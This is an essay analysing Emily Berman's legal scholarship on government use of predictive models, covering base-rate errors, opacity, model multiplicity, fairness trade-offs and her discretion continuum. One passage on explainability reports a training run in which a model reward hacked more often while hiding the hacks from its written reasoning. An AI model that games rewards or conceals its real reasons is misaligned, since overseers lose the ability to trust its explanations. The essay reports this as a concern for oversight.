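# Emily Berman on AI in national security and intelligence decision-making

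## Berman's work and how security agencies use predictive models

Emily Berman, a law professor at the University of Houston, asks whether security and law-enforcement officials may act on the predictions of computer models, even models that are nearly always right. In her 2018 article *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, she argues that this depends on how much freedom the law already gives the official. She thinks agencies should use the models for decisions the law leaves largely to official judgment, but not for decisions closely limited by the Constitution, a statute or a regulation.

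Berman came to AI in national security from the study of executive power. Her faculty profile, the University of Houston Law Center's *Emily Berman*, describes her as a constitutional scholar who looks for places where the law restrains the executive too little and proposes new checks. She works mainly on national security law and also uses administrative law, which governs how agencies make and follow rules. An older biography, the University of Michigan Law School's *Emily Berman*, adds that she spent four years as counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. Her 2011 report for the center, *Domestic Intelligence*, dealt with the FBI's new powers. In an article for The Atlantic's website, *When Did It Become Legal to Spy on Americans?* (2011), she objected that the bureau had made it easier to collect information about innocent people, who had little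 say in the matter.

Two of her law review articles are about machine learning, in which a computer builds a model from data instead of following rules written by a person. The 2018 article makes the general argument. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020) is about stops, searches and arrests that require suspicion of the particular person under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. It argues that no level of statistical accuracy can supply that suspicion. Two more articles are about the data agencies hold. *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2017) argues that an agency can combine lawfully collected records to learn things no single record would show, and that some queries of this kind should count as searches in their own right. *Reimagining Surveillance Law* (2023) catalogues two decades of violations of surveillance rules and argues that the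 present system makes them inevitable. Although it is not about machine learning, it is relevant to how far agencies can be trusted to obey limits on using machine learning.

Lawfare and Just Security, two websites on national security law, also list Berman as a contributor. None of her commentary there appears to deal with machine learning, so the source for her views on AI is her scholarship.

### How a predictive model is made

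Berman starts with data mining, the extraction of knowledge from large collections of records. An analyst who searches a database for every US person who has travelled to Afghanistan since 2001 already knows what she is looking for. In machine learning, the computer finds the pattern, and the analyst cannot say beforehand what it will be. Berman focuses on predictive models, which use these patterns to estimate something unknown, such as whether a traveller is a threat.

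Building a predictive model usually begins with a training set, a collection of examples for which people already know the right answer. Each example has features, which are the facts that describe it, and a target, which is what the model has to predict. Berman's illustration is a large set of images labelled "cat" and "not-cat". An algorithm, or sequence of instructions, processes the labelled images and produces a model, which is a mathematical description of how the features relate to the label. In a border programme, the features might be a traveller's route and past trips, and the target might be whether similar travellers turned out to be smugglers.

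A model that labels its training images correctly can still fail on new ones. Any large dataset contains accidental patterns, and the model can learn those instead of patterns that hold for cats in general. Developers therefore hold back some of the labelled data as a test set, run the model on it without the labels, and compare its output with the known answers. A good result shows that the model can "generalize" to new cases, at least those that resemble the test set, though it can still perform worse in the field.

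If several models pass, somebody has to choose among them. No type of algorithm is best at every task. The most accurate model overall may produce many false positives (innocent people or harmless things flagged as threats), while another may produce more false negatives (real threats that it misses). People also make choices much earlier, when they decide which features to include, often favouring those that are cheap and easy to obtain, and how to repair incomplete records. In practice, they go back and forth among these steps many times.

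Unsupervised learning, a looser method, uses no labels. The computer only groups the records or finds regularities in them. It might sort households into cat owners, dog owners and those without pets, or find that people who buy cat food also tend to buy Cheetos. People have to judge whether such a finding means anything, and without known answers there is no test set for checking a prediction based on it.

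### The agency programmes

Berman's survey describes government uses of predictive models as of 2018, and she warns that it is incomplete because agencies keep much of this work secret. By October 2016, more than sixty local police departments used a product called PredPol to forecast where crimes might occur. Federal programmes are more varied, and some focus on individuals.

The FBI had a list of 48 questions for agents to answer about a terrorism suspect, including whether the person was a religious convert, had recently suffered a personal loss, or had immediate access to weapons. The answers produced a score from zero to one hundred for how likely the suspect was to carry out a violent act and how committed they were to a violent ideology. The weights given to the answers drew on data about past suspects, both those who had turned to violence and those who had not. Berman relies here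 on reporting by The Intercept, which said only that the bureau used some "statistical methodology". She reasonably calls that an algorithm, but the term doesn't specify whether a computer learned the weights or an analyst set them.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), used the Automated Targeting System to give risk scores to cargo entering or leaving the country and to vehicles and people crossing the land border. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened air passengers through Secure Flight, which combined the agency's own data with risk assessments from the airlines.

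Two further programmes dealt less with individual suspects. Mercury, a project of the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, aimed to analyse intercepted foreign communications automatically to anticipate or detect terrorist activity, civil unrest and disease outbreaks. The Department of Defense's Project Maven applied machine learning to aerial imagery. The military had far more of this imagery than its analysts could view. The department already foresaw using similar tools for targeting.

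The border programmes are the easiest to trace to the present. DHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses, and Nextgov reported in *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) that law enforcement was the most common application in the 2025 edition. One entry, DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), describes a CBP tool that searches social media and other open sources for possible threats and for reasons to refuse a person admission. DHS lists the tool as deployed and "high-impact". An officer or analyst reviews what it finds, and according to the entry, its output is never the sole basis for a decision.

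The Automated Targeting System is also still in use. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update*, a 2017 text that reappeared in a 2025 filing, describes it as a "decision support tool" that compares information about travellers and cargo with law-enforcement and intelligence data, using "risk-based scenarios". Critics writing in Just Security say that CBP and TSA formulate rules about which patterns of behaviour suggest a higher risk, relying on the system's store of airline and border records. Rules written by officials are not machine learning in Berman's sense, and those officials could explain them if they chose. But Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, says in the podcast *Securing the Border* that the agency also uses AI and machine learning in its targeting models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any one flag comes from a rule and how much from a model, and Berman's objections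 apply fully only to the model.

The official descriptions also do not specify how much weight the officer gives the flag. Even an officer who makes the final decision may find it hard to let through someone the system has marked as dangerous.

### Obstacles to accuracy

Before her main argument, Berman gives practical reasons why predictive models may be wrong. Some of these problems affect any large data project. Two databases may list the same man as "H. J. Potter" and "Potter, Harry J.", and the computer has to work out that he is one person. The federal government struggled for years to merge twelve watch lists kept by nine agencies. The *Data Mining Whitepaper* (2025) from EPIC, a privacy campaign group, still lists "dubious data sources" and "unreliable outputs" among the inherent weaknesses of government data mining.

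Other obstacles are worse in security work than elsewhere. A predictive model needs past cases. Berman notes that developers of models for credit card fraud can draw on some 900 million cards in the United States, about ten million of which criminals misuse every year. Terrorist attacks, by contrast, are rare and differ in planning, personnel and execution, so many scholars doubt that they follow any stable pattern. Researchers have had some success in predicting when attacks are likely, but predicting who will commit one is harder. A 2016 study that Berman cites found that the supposed warning signs, such as a personal crisis or a desire for status, also appear in the lives of a great many people who never turn to violence.

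Smugglers and terrorists will change their habits once they discover which ones attract attention, whereas Amazon's customers have no reason to hide from Amazon. Some models are also easy to fool. Berman mentions an experiment in which researchers made a model label a picture of a car as a dog by changing a single pixel. A model that did well on last year's test set may therefore lose accuracy faster at a border than it would in a shop.

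The hardest obstacle to remove seems to be the lack of feedback. If Netflix recommends a film and the viewer gives it one star, the company learns that its model erred. If PredPol forecasts a burglary in some neighbourhood, the police can see whether one happens. But if a model marks a foreign traveller as a terrorism risk and officers refuse her entry, she cannot prove that she would have done nothing, and the agency cannot find out. The same is true of a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail as a flight risk. Berman points out that a model in these settings can learn from its false negatives, which become apparent when something goes wrong, but never from its false positives. She concludes that the model loses much of its ability to correct itself. An agency that cannot count its false positives also does not really know its accuracy rate.

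The rarity of real threats causes a second problem, even when the model is very good. In a hypothetical example, a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 real threats, and a model correctly classifies 99 percent of them and 99 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 2,970 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Innocent people | 2,999,970 | 296,997,030 | 299,997,000 |
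| Everyone | 3,002,940 | 296,997,060 | 300,000,000 |

The model catches nearly all the threats, but it also flags about three million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half the flags to be correct while catching the same number of threats, the model could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

Berman reaches the same order of magnitude with a simpler calculation. She writes that a model that predicts with 99 percent accuracy who will become a terrorist would identify three million suspects in a US population of about 300 million. That is one percent of the population, which works as an estimate because almost everyone is innocent, so almost every error is a false positive. The estimate assumes that the model errs about equally often on terrorists and innocent people, which the phrase "99 percent accurate" does not guarantee. Her own footnote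 gives a counterexample in which a model clears everyone in a database of one hundred people, one of them a terrorist. That model is 99 percent accurate but misses the terrorist. In the imaginary country above, a model that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999 percent of the time. A single accuracy figure from an agency or a vendor is therefore of very little use for judging a search for rare threats, which requires both error rates and a rough idea of how many threats there are.

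The 99 percent model can still help an agency decide where to look first. A random member of the population has a one in 100,000 chance of being a threat, while a person the model flags has a chance of about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher. That is still far too low to justify an arrest.

Berman expects many of these problems to shrink as the technology improves, and she does not rest her case on them. She asks her main question on the assumption that the models are right 99 percent of the time. Her optimism looks reasonable for matching names across databases. It is harder to share for the other uses, because better software will not supply more terrorist attacks to learn from or reveal what a traveller would have done if officers had let her in. But the assumption is a concession that makes her case harder to argue, since she must explain how the models could still threaten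 the rule of law in some settings without a high error rate. She points to their opacity, the arbitrary way their remaining errors fall, and the human judgments hidden inside them.

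## Why an accurate model can still conflict with the rule of law

Berman argues that even an accurate model may harm the rule of law. She bases her account of the rule of law on what the leading theories share, without offering one of her own, and relies most on the legal scholar Richard Fallon, who lists five elements. People must be able to understand the law. It must in practice guide what they do, stay reasonably stable, and bind officials as well as private citizens. People must also have procedures for challenging a government decision and demanding reasons for it. Countries meet these conditions to varying degrees, and she notes that the United States already has some classified court rulings and some administrative decisions that nobody can appeal.

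### The three values

One purpose of these elements is to let people plan their lives. If the rules are public and stable, a person knows what will attract the state's attention and can avoid it. Some of the writers Berman cites, including Lon Fuller, defend this for its practical benefits, while Joseph Raz and others say it respects human dignity. Jeremy Waldron makes a similar point about legal procedures, which treat a person as someone with her own view of how a rule applies to her.

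Another purpose of the rule of law is to keep officials from using power arbitrarily. They may coerce someone for breaking a known rule, but not for belonging to an unpopular group or offending an official, and they owe her a justification that she could in principle understand. Officials keep some discretion, but within limits that a neutral third party can enforce.

Berman also discusses legitimacy, meaning that a government deserves respect and public acceptance. She hesitates to call it a separate value because it largely follows from the others. People have better grounds to accept a burden when the same rules apply to everyone and they can contest the decision.

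Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee any of these rule-of-law requirements. A government that jailed only guilty people could still violate all of them if nobody could find out the rules or make it explain its decisions. Berman can therefore accept that a model is right 99 percent of the time and still object to it.

### Opacity

A predictive model is opaque when nobody can explain, in terms people understand, how it reached its output. Sometimes the cause is secrecy, as when a company guards its trade secrets or an agency fears that smugglers would adapt. But Berman is mainly concerned with models so complex that even their programmers cannot follow them. Publishing the source code of such a model would not help much, because experts often miss things when they read code. She also considers a proposal to prove by technical means that an agency applied the same procedure to everyone. Such proof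 might raise public confidence, but she does not count it as transparency.

Her best argument here concerns arbitrary power. If an officer tells a traveller that he stopped her because she visited a town where smugglers meet, she can show him an invitation to a wedding there. If he can say only that "the algorithm identified you", she doesn't know which fact to correct or explain, and she has no grounds for an appeal. The officer can't justify the decision either, because he doesn't know the reasons for it.

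Berman's argument about planning is weaker. She says people cannot plan their lives when innocent habits may count against them without their knowledge, though she concedes that the law itself stays public and only its administration is secret. But travellers can't predict an officer's hunches either. An agency would also want to hide what its model looks for even if every programmer understood the model, so a better explanation would not necessarily reach travellers.

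Berman cites studies showing that people accept decisions more readily when they think the process is fair. She also cites research in which people who had seen an algorithm err were less likely to trust it over a human forecaster, even when it did better overall. A footnote, however, mentions a review that found over-reliance on automation across many fields. Because Berman defines legitimacy by what deserves acceptance, she has to rely on the argument about reasons rather than on these findings about what the public accepts, which may change.

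### Other tools that nobody can explain

The obvious objection is that people often rely on opaque tools. Berman quickly dismisses the comparison to prescription drugs and spam filters, because individuals choose to use them and they involve no government coercion. Radar guns, breathalysers and DNA tests are harder for her to dismiss, because the government uses them against people.

She answers that national standards and oversight exist for these tools but not for predictive models. That was a fair description in 2018, but it supports writing standards for models rather than avoiding them. She also says that drivers know they can avoid triggering a radar gun by not speeding, whereas nobody knows what to avoid doing so that a model won't flag them. This distinction holds for radar guns and breathalysers because they measure the offence itself. It fits DNA tests less well, since an innocent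 person can leave DNA at a place where a crime later happens. The better distinction is that a DNA test concerns something that has already happened and a second laboratory can repeat it, whereas no laboratory can check a forecast of what a traveller would have done.

Juries don't explain their verdicts either, but Berman replies that other legal safeguards constrain them. Judges control what evidence jurors see, jurors have to agree with one another, and a court may overturn a verdict if a juror expresses racial prejudice. Before trial, the government must also have probable cause and decide to prosecute. An agency could copy some of these safeguards by limiting the data a model receives or requiring several models to agree. But the comparison still supports Berman's argument, for a reason she doesn't quite give. A defendant hears the evidence and can answer it before the jury decides, even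 though the jury's reasoning is hidden, whereas a person with an unexplained risk score never hears the case against them.

Police officers can also conceal their reasons. Under *Whren v. United States*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision, a stop is lawful if objective grounds for it exist, whatever the officer's real motive. Berman argues that the officer must still produce those grounds, which is a sound objection at least to models that provide none.

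Berman calls drug-sniffing dogs the most compelling parallel, since nobody knows what the dog noticed and the only reason to trust it is its record. She replies that dogs have to pass accredited training and that they look for one specific thing. The training is not very reassuring, because she also cites a study in which handlers' beliefs affected when their dogs gave an alert. Her second reply is much stronger, because a dog's mistake usually does little harm and officers discover it as soon as they open the bag.

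But that reply has nothing to do with transparency. If a dog is acceptable because its mistakes are small and easy to find, so is an opaque model that picks suitcases for inspection. Berman accepts this, and includes dog sniffs among the decisions for which officials might properly use machine learning. Opacity alone is therefore not a sufficient objection, but it becomes serious when the decision is grave and nobody can check it afterwards, as when officers refuse someone entry to the country.

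### Arbitrary errors

Two models built from the same data can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different people. Berman imagines two models that screen 100 passengers for the No-Fly list, each classifying 85 correctly. The 15 passengers one model misclassifies may be entirely different from the 15 the other does. The agency's choice of model then determines who is harmed, and nothing the passengers did explains the difference.

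Another reason errors are arbitrary, Berman argues, is that a model uses only the data it receives. Psychologists call this the "broken leg" problem. A man who has gone to the cinema every Friday for a year will stay at home this week if he has broken his leg, but a model without that fact will predict that he goes. Similarly, a defendant who looks like a flight risk on paper may have decided after her arrest to change her life.

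Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. How much it matters seems to vary a good deal. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced a measure called self-consistency, roughly the chance that two models trained in the same way on different samples will agree about a given person. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) applied the measure to data from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and found that about 20 percent of the predictions amounted to a coin flip.

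Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy from records of more than 17,500 releases. On average, two models made the same prediction for 91 percent of prisoners. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent, and the differences mostly concerned people close to the cut-off between the two predictions. The predictions were this similar even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts.

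A high rate of agreement between models is less reassuring when threats are rare. Suppose two models are each 99 percent accurate, and each wrongly flags about three million people in a country of 300 million. If they flagged entirely different innocent people, they would still agree about 98 percent of the population, but their lists of suspects would have almost nobody in common except the real threats. That is the worst case, and models built from the same records would probably overlap much more, but the agreement rate alone cannot rule it out.

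Human errors are arbitrary in this way too. A traveller's treatment may depend on whether she meets a strict or a lenient officer, while a single model at least gives the same result to everyone with the same data. Berman replies that human mistakes have a human rationale, and that people can take account of a surprising fact. The first reply repeats the opacity objection. The second is sound, but an officer reviewing a model's output could also notice such a fact, if he is willing to overrule the model.

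The remaining difference between a model and an officer is how many decisions their errors affect. An officer's poor judgment affects the people at his counter, and a traveller he misjudges may meet someone else next time. If a model is wrong about her, it will probably be wrong at every crossing until the model or her data changes. This is a good reason to worry about widely used models, but it does not show that they are more arbitrary than officials.

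Singh and Castillo also propose a partial remedy in which each prisoner gets the lowest score that any of the models produces. A prisoner then counts as a likely reoffender only if every model predicts it. They justify this by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. However, the prison then misses more people who do reoffend, which an agency looking for terrorists might be unwilling to accept.

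### Human choices inside the model

Deciding how many innocent people to flag to catch one more threat is a policy choice. Berman observes that some officials would rather inconvenience ten men than let one terrorist board an aircraft, while others would give more weight to the ten. Developers have to build some answer into the model, and an overall accuracy figure can hide which one they chose. Singh and Castillo's results for 1,881 prisoners released in 2019 illustrate this.

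| Method | Correct overall | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, the tool in use | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New points-based model | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi and the lowest-score method are almost equally accurate, but they make different errors. RisCanvi misses most of the people who reoffend. The lowest-score method wrongly flags five times as many people as RisCanvi does.

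Other choices look more technical, such as whether to enter a person's income as an exact figure or sort it into bands, but the width of the bands can affect the result. Developers' choice of data can also build in old prejudices. Berman cites New York's stop-and-frisk records, in which 83 percent of the people stopped were black or Hispanic. A model trained on these records might treat race as a sign of crime. She adds that models can also reduce bias, because developers can correct for a known prejudice more reliably than a police officer can ignore it.

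Her main example is the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that its scores were right about 60 percent of the time for both races and that it had designed them to be equally accurate. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of researchers independently showed that no score can be fair in both senses when the groups have different rates of rearrest.

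An illustration with invented numbers shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| People the model flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

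false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the model misses. In the illustration, v is 0.8 and m is 0.2 for both groups. Only p differs, so the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, p was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

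The developers could equalize the false positive rates by flagging more people in group B. They would have to wrongly flag 16 of its 80 non-reoffenders. Even if they also flagged all 20 reoffenders, only 20 of the 36 flags, or 56 percent, would be correct. Chouldechova similarly rearranged the real scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races. ProPublica reports that the predictions were then correct 59 percent of the time for white defendants and 69 percent for black defendants. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), the conflict disappears only when the groups reoffend at equal rates or the model has no false positives.

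The conflict is between equal false positive rates and what researchers call predictive parity, which means that flags are correct equally often in both groups. Berman describes it as a conflict between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy. Taken literally, that is wrong, because a model can have both. If it misclassifies 10 percent of reoffenders and 10 percent of everyone else in each group, it is 90 percent accurate in both, with equal false positive rates. In the illustration above, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but the model correctly classifies 80 percent of group A and 92 percent of group B.

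The slip doesn't damage her argument. An official wants to know how far he can trust a flag, while an innocent person wants to know how likely she is to be flagged. Both are reasonable definitions of fairness, and mathematics can't determine which to use. Requiring fairness between groups can also make predictions about individuals more arbitrary, according to earlier work cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026). Singh and Castillo suspect that their own fairness requirements had the opposite effect and helped the models agree.

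Every screening policy involves choices like these, even one that officials write down in a manual. Berman objects that in a model they look like arithmetic, so the public may not realize that anyone made a choice. Employees of a private company defined equality for COMPAS. Who should make such choices is partly a question about oversight, but concealing them is a problem for legitimacy whoever makes them.

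### Progress in explaining models

Berman wrote in 2018 that researchers had begun work on explainable AI but that "to date there is no such thing". This was somewhat too strong even then, because she also says that people can explain decision trees in plain language, and one of her footnotes cites a proposed technique for explaining individual predictions. Her more careful claim is that the most powerful models tend to be the least intelligible, so an agency that insisted on explanations would have to accept worse predictions.

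That trade-off now looks small for some tasks. The points-based model in the Catalan study adds up whole-number points for facts about a prisoner, and anyone can check the sum. Singh and Castillo compared it with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. The average of each model's success rates on reoffenders and non-reoffenders was 70.0 percent for the points system and 70.7 percent for CatBoost. They also built the points system so that progress in rehabilitation can only lower a prisoner's score. A prisoner who could see the scoring could plan how to improve their score, and Berman wants the law to protect that kind of planning.

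But prisoners and staff usually cannot see such a tool's scoring rule, so an intelligible model may still be secret in practice. The study also used 43 facts from prison evaluations, so it is not evidence that a points system could interpret aerial images or intercepted messages, for which developers tend to use neural networks.

Language models, which are also neural networks, now often write out their reasoning before they answer. An officer could read this reasoning and pass it on to the traveller, but the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a relevant case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which training made a model less open about what it was doing.

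Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training had put pressure on the written reasoning. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it took a shortcut that earned a good score without properly doing the task. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

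This was one small run on tasks unlike border screening, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a security tool would give misleading reasons. The mechanism is still a concern for an agency, because if developers reward a model for giving reasons that reviewers like, it may learn to leave out those they would reject, such as a traveller's religion, while still acting on them. Berman's premise needs updating because models can now produce explanations easily, but officials may not be able to rely on those explanations.

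*Whren* requires only objective grounds for a police officer's decision, even if the officer hides his motives. An agency might use the same argument to defend a decision made with a prediction. The argument works if an official checks the stated facts and they justify the decision by themselves, but he could then have made the same decision without the prediction. If the facts are not enough, he is relying on the score, and a plausible list of reasons makes this harder to notice.

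### What a full explanation would leave

If researchers solved this problem and every flagged traveller received a complete and truthful explanation, the opacity objection would no longer apply. Berman allows for this possibility, since she says she is describing machine learning as it currently exists. If the agency withheld the explanation, the traveller could still object to the secrecy, but the same objection would apply to a secret rule written by an official.

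Explaining the model would reveal the developers' choices, such as preferring reliable flags to equal false positive rates, or accepting many false positives to avoid missing a threat. But the developers would still have made these policy choices, and an explanation would not give them the authority to do so.

The objection about arbitrary errors is the most likely to outlast technical progress. The traveller would learn why this model flagged her, but not why the agency used it when another model, just as accurate, would not have flagged her. She could at least point out a fact the model lacked, if an official was prepared to listen. It is awkward for Berman that this objection is also the one that applies most easily to human officials.

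## When officials may rely on a prediction: the discretion continuum

Berman thinks the damage these defects cause depends on the decision, so she does not argue that agencies should give up predictive models. The last part of her 2018 article proposes a way to tell tolerable uses from dangerous ones.

Berman argues that people need firmer protection against arbitrary interception of their emails than against an arbitrary stop in the street, because the interception does more harm. American law, she observes, already mostly gives officials less discretion when a wrong decision would hurt an innocent person more. A police officer who reasonably suspects a crime can stop someone on his own authority, but an agency that wants an American's communications for foreign intelligence must get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. If the pattern holds, the amount of discretion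 an official has is a rough guide to how much harm an unexplained prediction could do.

Berman calls the resulting order of decisions the discretion continuum. These are some of her examples, from the least constrained to the most.

| Decision | What the official needs |
|---|---|
| Sending a patrol to a neighbourhood | No particular reason |
| Following someone in public | No particular reason |
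| Opening a suitcase at the border | No suspicion of the owner |
| Stopping someone briefly in the street | Reasonable suspicion |
| Arresting someone or searching a home | Probable cause |
| Jailing a defendant before trial as dangerous | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Convicting a defendant | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt |

Berman doesn't say exactly where predictions stop being acceptable. She explains in a footnote that she aims only to establish discretion as the variable that matters most. She accepts that people may disagree about whether a street stop belongs with patrols or with arrests.

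### Why models help most where officials are freest

Berman argues that models do less harm where officials have more discretion, because the law leaves officials free in cases where their mistakes do individuals relatively little harm. Nobody is entitled to know where the police will patrol tomorrow, and a traveller whose bag officers open for no reason loses a few minutes. She admits that her conclusion looks backwards, since machine learning fits badly with the rule of law, which exists to limit discretion.

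Discretion also leaves room for prejudice, since an officer who needs no reason to follow someone can act on a hunch or a dislike. Courts have sometimes responded by requiring a fixed rule, such as stopping every tenth car at a drunk-driving checkpoint. A federal appeals court approved bag searches on the New York subway partly because officers followed a formula. Berman thinks following a model could restrain officers in the same way and also lead to better choices. Police using one might search at West 4th Street station on the second Friday of each month from March to October. In a Los Angeles test that she cites, a model predicted twice as much crime as human analysts did, but police in Lincoln, Nebraska, learned little from such software that they didn't already know.

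All this assumes that developers have kept improper bias out of the model and spread its false positives fairly. That is a strong assumption for models trained on police records. If it is wrong, stopping every tenth car is safer, because a fixed interval cannot reflect anyone's prejudices.

Berman thinks models have less to offer in decisions about arrests, home searches and bail. Officials must already point to evidence and defend it before a judge, which limits bias and discourages wasted effort. An opaque prediction would add little and would remove the reasons this system depends on. If a judge treated Capricorns as more likely to jump bail, people would reject the star sign as irrelevant, but they might never find out that a model was doing the same.

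### Suspicion, due process and reasons

Berman uses two Supreme Court cases to explain individualized suspicion, which requires facts about the particular person. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern for drugs frisked everyone inside. The Court held that they needed reasonable suspicion of each person they frisked, and that being in the tavern was not enough. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), an informant told federal agents about a heroin dealer called "Blackie Toy" who owned a laundry on Leavenworth Street. They arrested James Wah Toy, who had a laundry there. But nothing in the record identified him as Blackie Toy, and the street apparently had more than one laundry run by someone of that name. The Court found no probable cause for the arrest.

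Berman concludes that a statistical likelihood, even one above 50 percent, does not amount to individualized suspicion. The two cases don't quite establish this, because the police in both lacked evidence that made any one person's guilt very likely. A judge who considered only the odds could have reached the same results. Berman also quotes the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, who observed that the Supreme Court had never had a case in which probability alone explicitly justified a stop. It is therefore hard to infer from either decision how the Court would treat a model that is right 99 percent of the time.

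Due process serves a similar purpose outside criminal investigations. Before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, it must give them a fair procedure, usually including notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of error, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. Berman argues that notice is little use if neither the person nor the official can understand how the model produced its result.

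*Mathews* is an awkward case for Berman, however. Under it, courts weigh the risk of error, so an agency with a very accurate model could cite the decision to argue for less procedure. To answer that argument, she has to show that the duty to give reasons has some value apart from catching mistakes, which her 2020 article tries to do.

### Why no level of accuracy is enough

In that article, Berman imagines an officer who has stopped a car for rolling through a stoplight. On her computer, a model that is right 80 percent of the time predicts that the car is probably carrying drugs. Berman says that the prediction alone doesn't justify searching the boot, and that a more accurate one wouldn't either. Accuracy is necessary, but the suspicion requirement also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure.

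Berman's argument depends on the difference between predicting something and explaining it. Suppose a reliable study finds drugs in 60 percent of a university's dormitory rooms. If police search one room and find nothing, the result needs no explanation, because the room was one of the other 40 percent. If they search a room after smelling marijuana smoke at the door and find nothing, something unusual must have happened. The smoke is a reason to search that room instead of the one next to it, and the student can dispute that reason.

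The legal scholar Frederick Schauer objects that all evidence rests on generalizations. A ban on pit bulls will catch some gentle dogs, but so will a ban on dogs that have bitten someone. Berman concedes this but replies that the second rule at least concerns what the dog has done. Her reply is a good argument against using a model that relies on age or address, but a weaker one against using a model that relies on where a traveller has been and what they have bought. Those are things the traveller has done, even if nobody can say why they are suspicious.

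Berman also cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their scenario, a city has 85 green cabs for every 15 blue ones, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that a blue cab caused an accident. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41 percent, but the participants said 80 percent. They came closer when the researchers told them instead that green cabs were involved in 85 percent of accidents, perhaps because this suggested a story about bad drivers. Berman takes this as evidence that people judge likelihood through explanations. The experiment is also evidence that a plausible witness can badly mislead people, which is a reason to let a court hear the statistics.

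A footnote weakens Berman's claim that no likelihood could be enough. She allows that some DNA evidence may be reliable enough to count as an explanation, and that computer models might one day be as reliable.

In the 2020 article, Berman goes further than she did in 2018. She now objects to statistical evidence of every kind and rules out predictions as the basis even for brief stops, which she had left open. The article deals only with decisions that require suspicion, so it leaves intact her support for models for other decisions. But it makes the continuum harder to defend.

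In 2018 Berman argued that models add little to low-discretion decisions because having to give reasons already restrains officials. In 2020 she repeated Justice Thurgood Marshall's list of facts that courts had accepted as signs of a drug courier, which included leaving the aircraft first, last and in the middle. When almost any behaviour counts as suspicious, she wrote, police discretion is "essentially unfettered". If so, having to give reasons restrains officials less than she had supposed, and a model might add more.

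The other difficulty concerns patrols, her standard example of a harmless use. If police patrol one neighbourhood because of a model's prediction, they will find drugs there, and the arrests will seem to confirm the prediction, even though they might have found as many on the local college campus if they had looked. A bad patrol forecast may therefore do individuals little harm on any one day but a good deal over several years.

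### The No-Fly List and the border

Berman puts the No-Fly List at both ends of the continuum. A footnote cites nominations to the list as a high-discretion decision, while the main text counts the right to board an aircraft among the interests that call for tight limits. Perhaps she sees these as separate steps, so that officials may use a model to nominate someone but need reasons to stop that person from flying. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon required the government to tell people whether they were on the list and why, in a form that let them contest their inclusion with evidence. A score alone would not meet that requirement, so an agency expecting a challenge would also need facts.

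This notice comes after the listing, so if a model has flagged the wrong person, she may remain unable to fly while she contests it. A nomination that leads straight to a listing has grave consequences, even if the law requires little of the official who makes it. On Berman's own principles, an analyst could use a model to help decide whom to look into, but before the listing takes effect, the analyst should have reasons that can be contested.

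Foreigners whom officers turn away at the border have even less protection. They can be separated from their families or lose a job, yet US law gives officials wide discretion over whom to admit, and courts seldom intervene. Read literally, the continuum would favour using machine learning for this decision. But Berman also uses the refused traveller as her example of an error that nobody can discover. She returns to the case in 2020, describing a refusal based on reasonable suspicion as an error "insulated from challenge", but she doesn't say where the decision belongs on the continuum.

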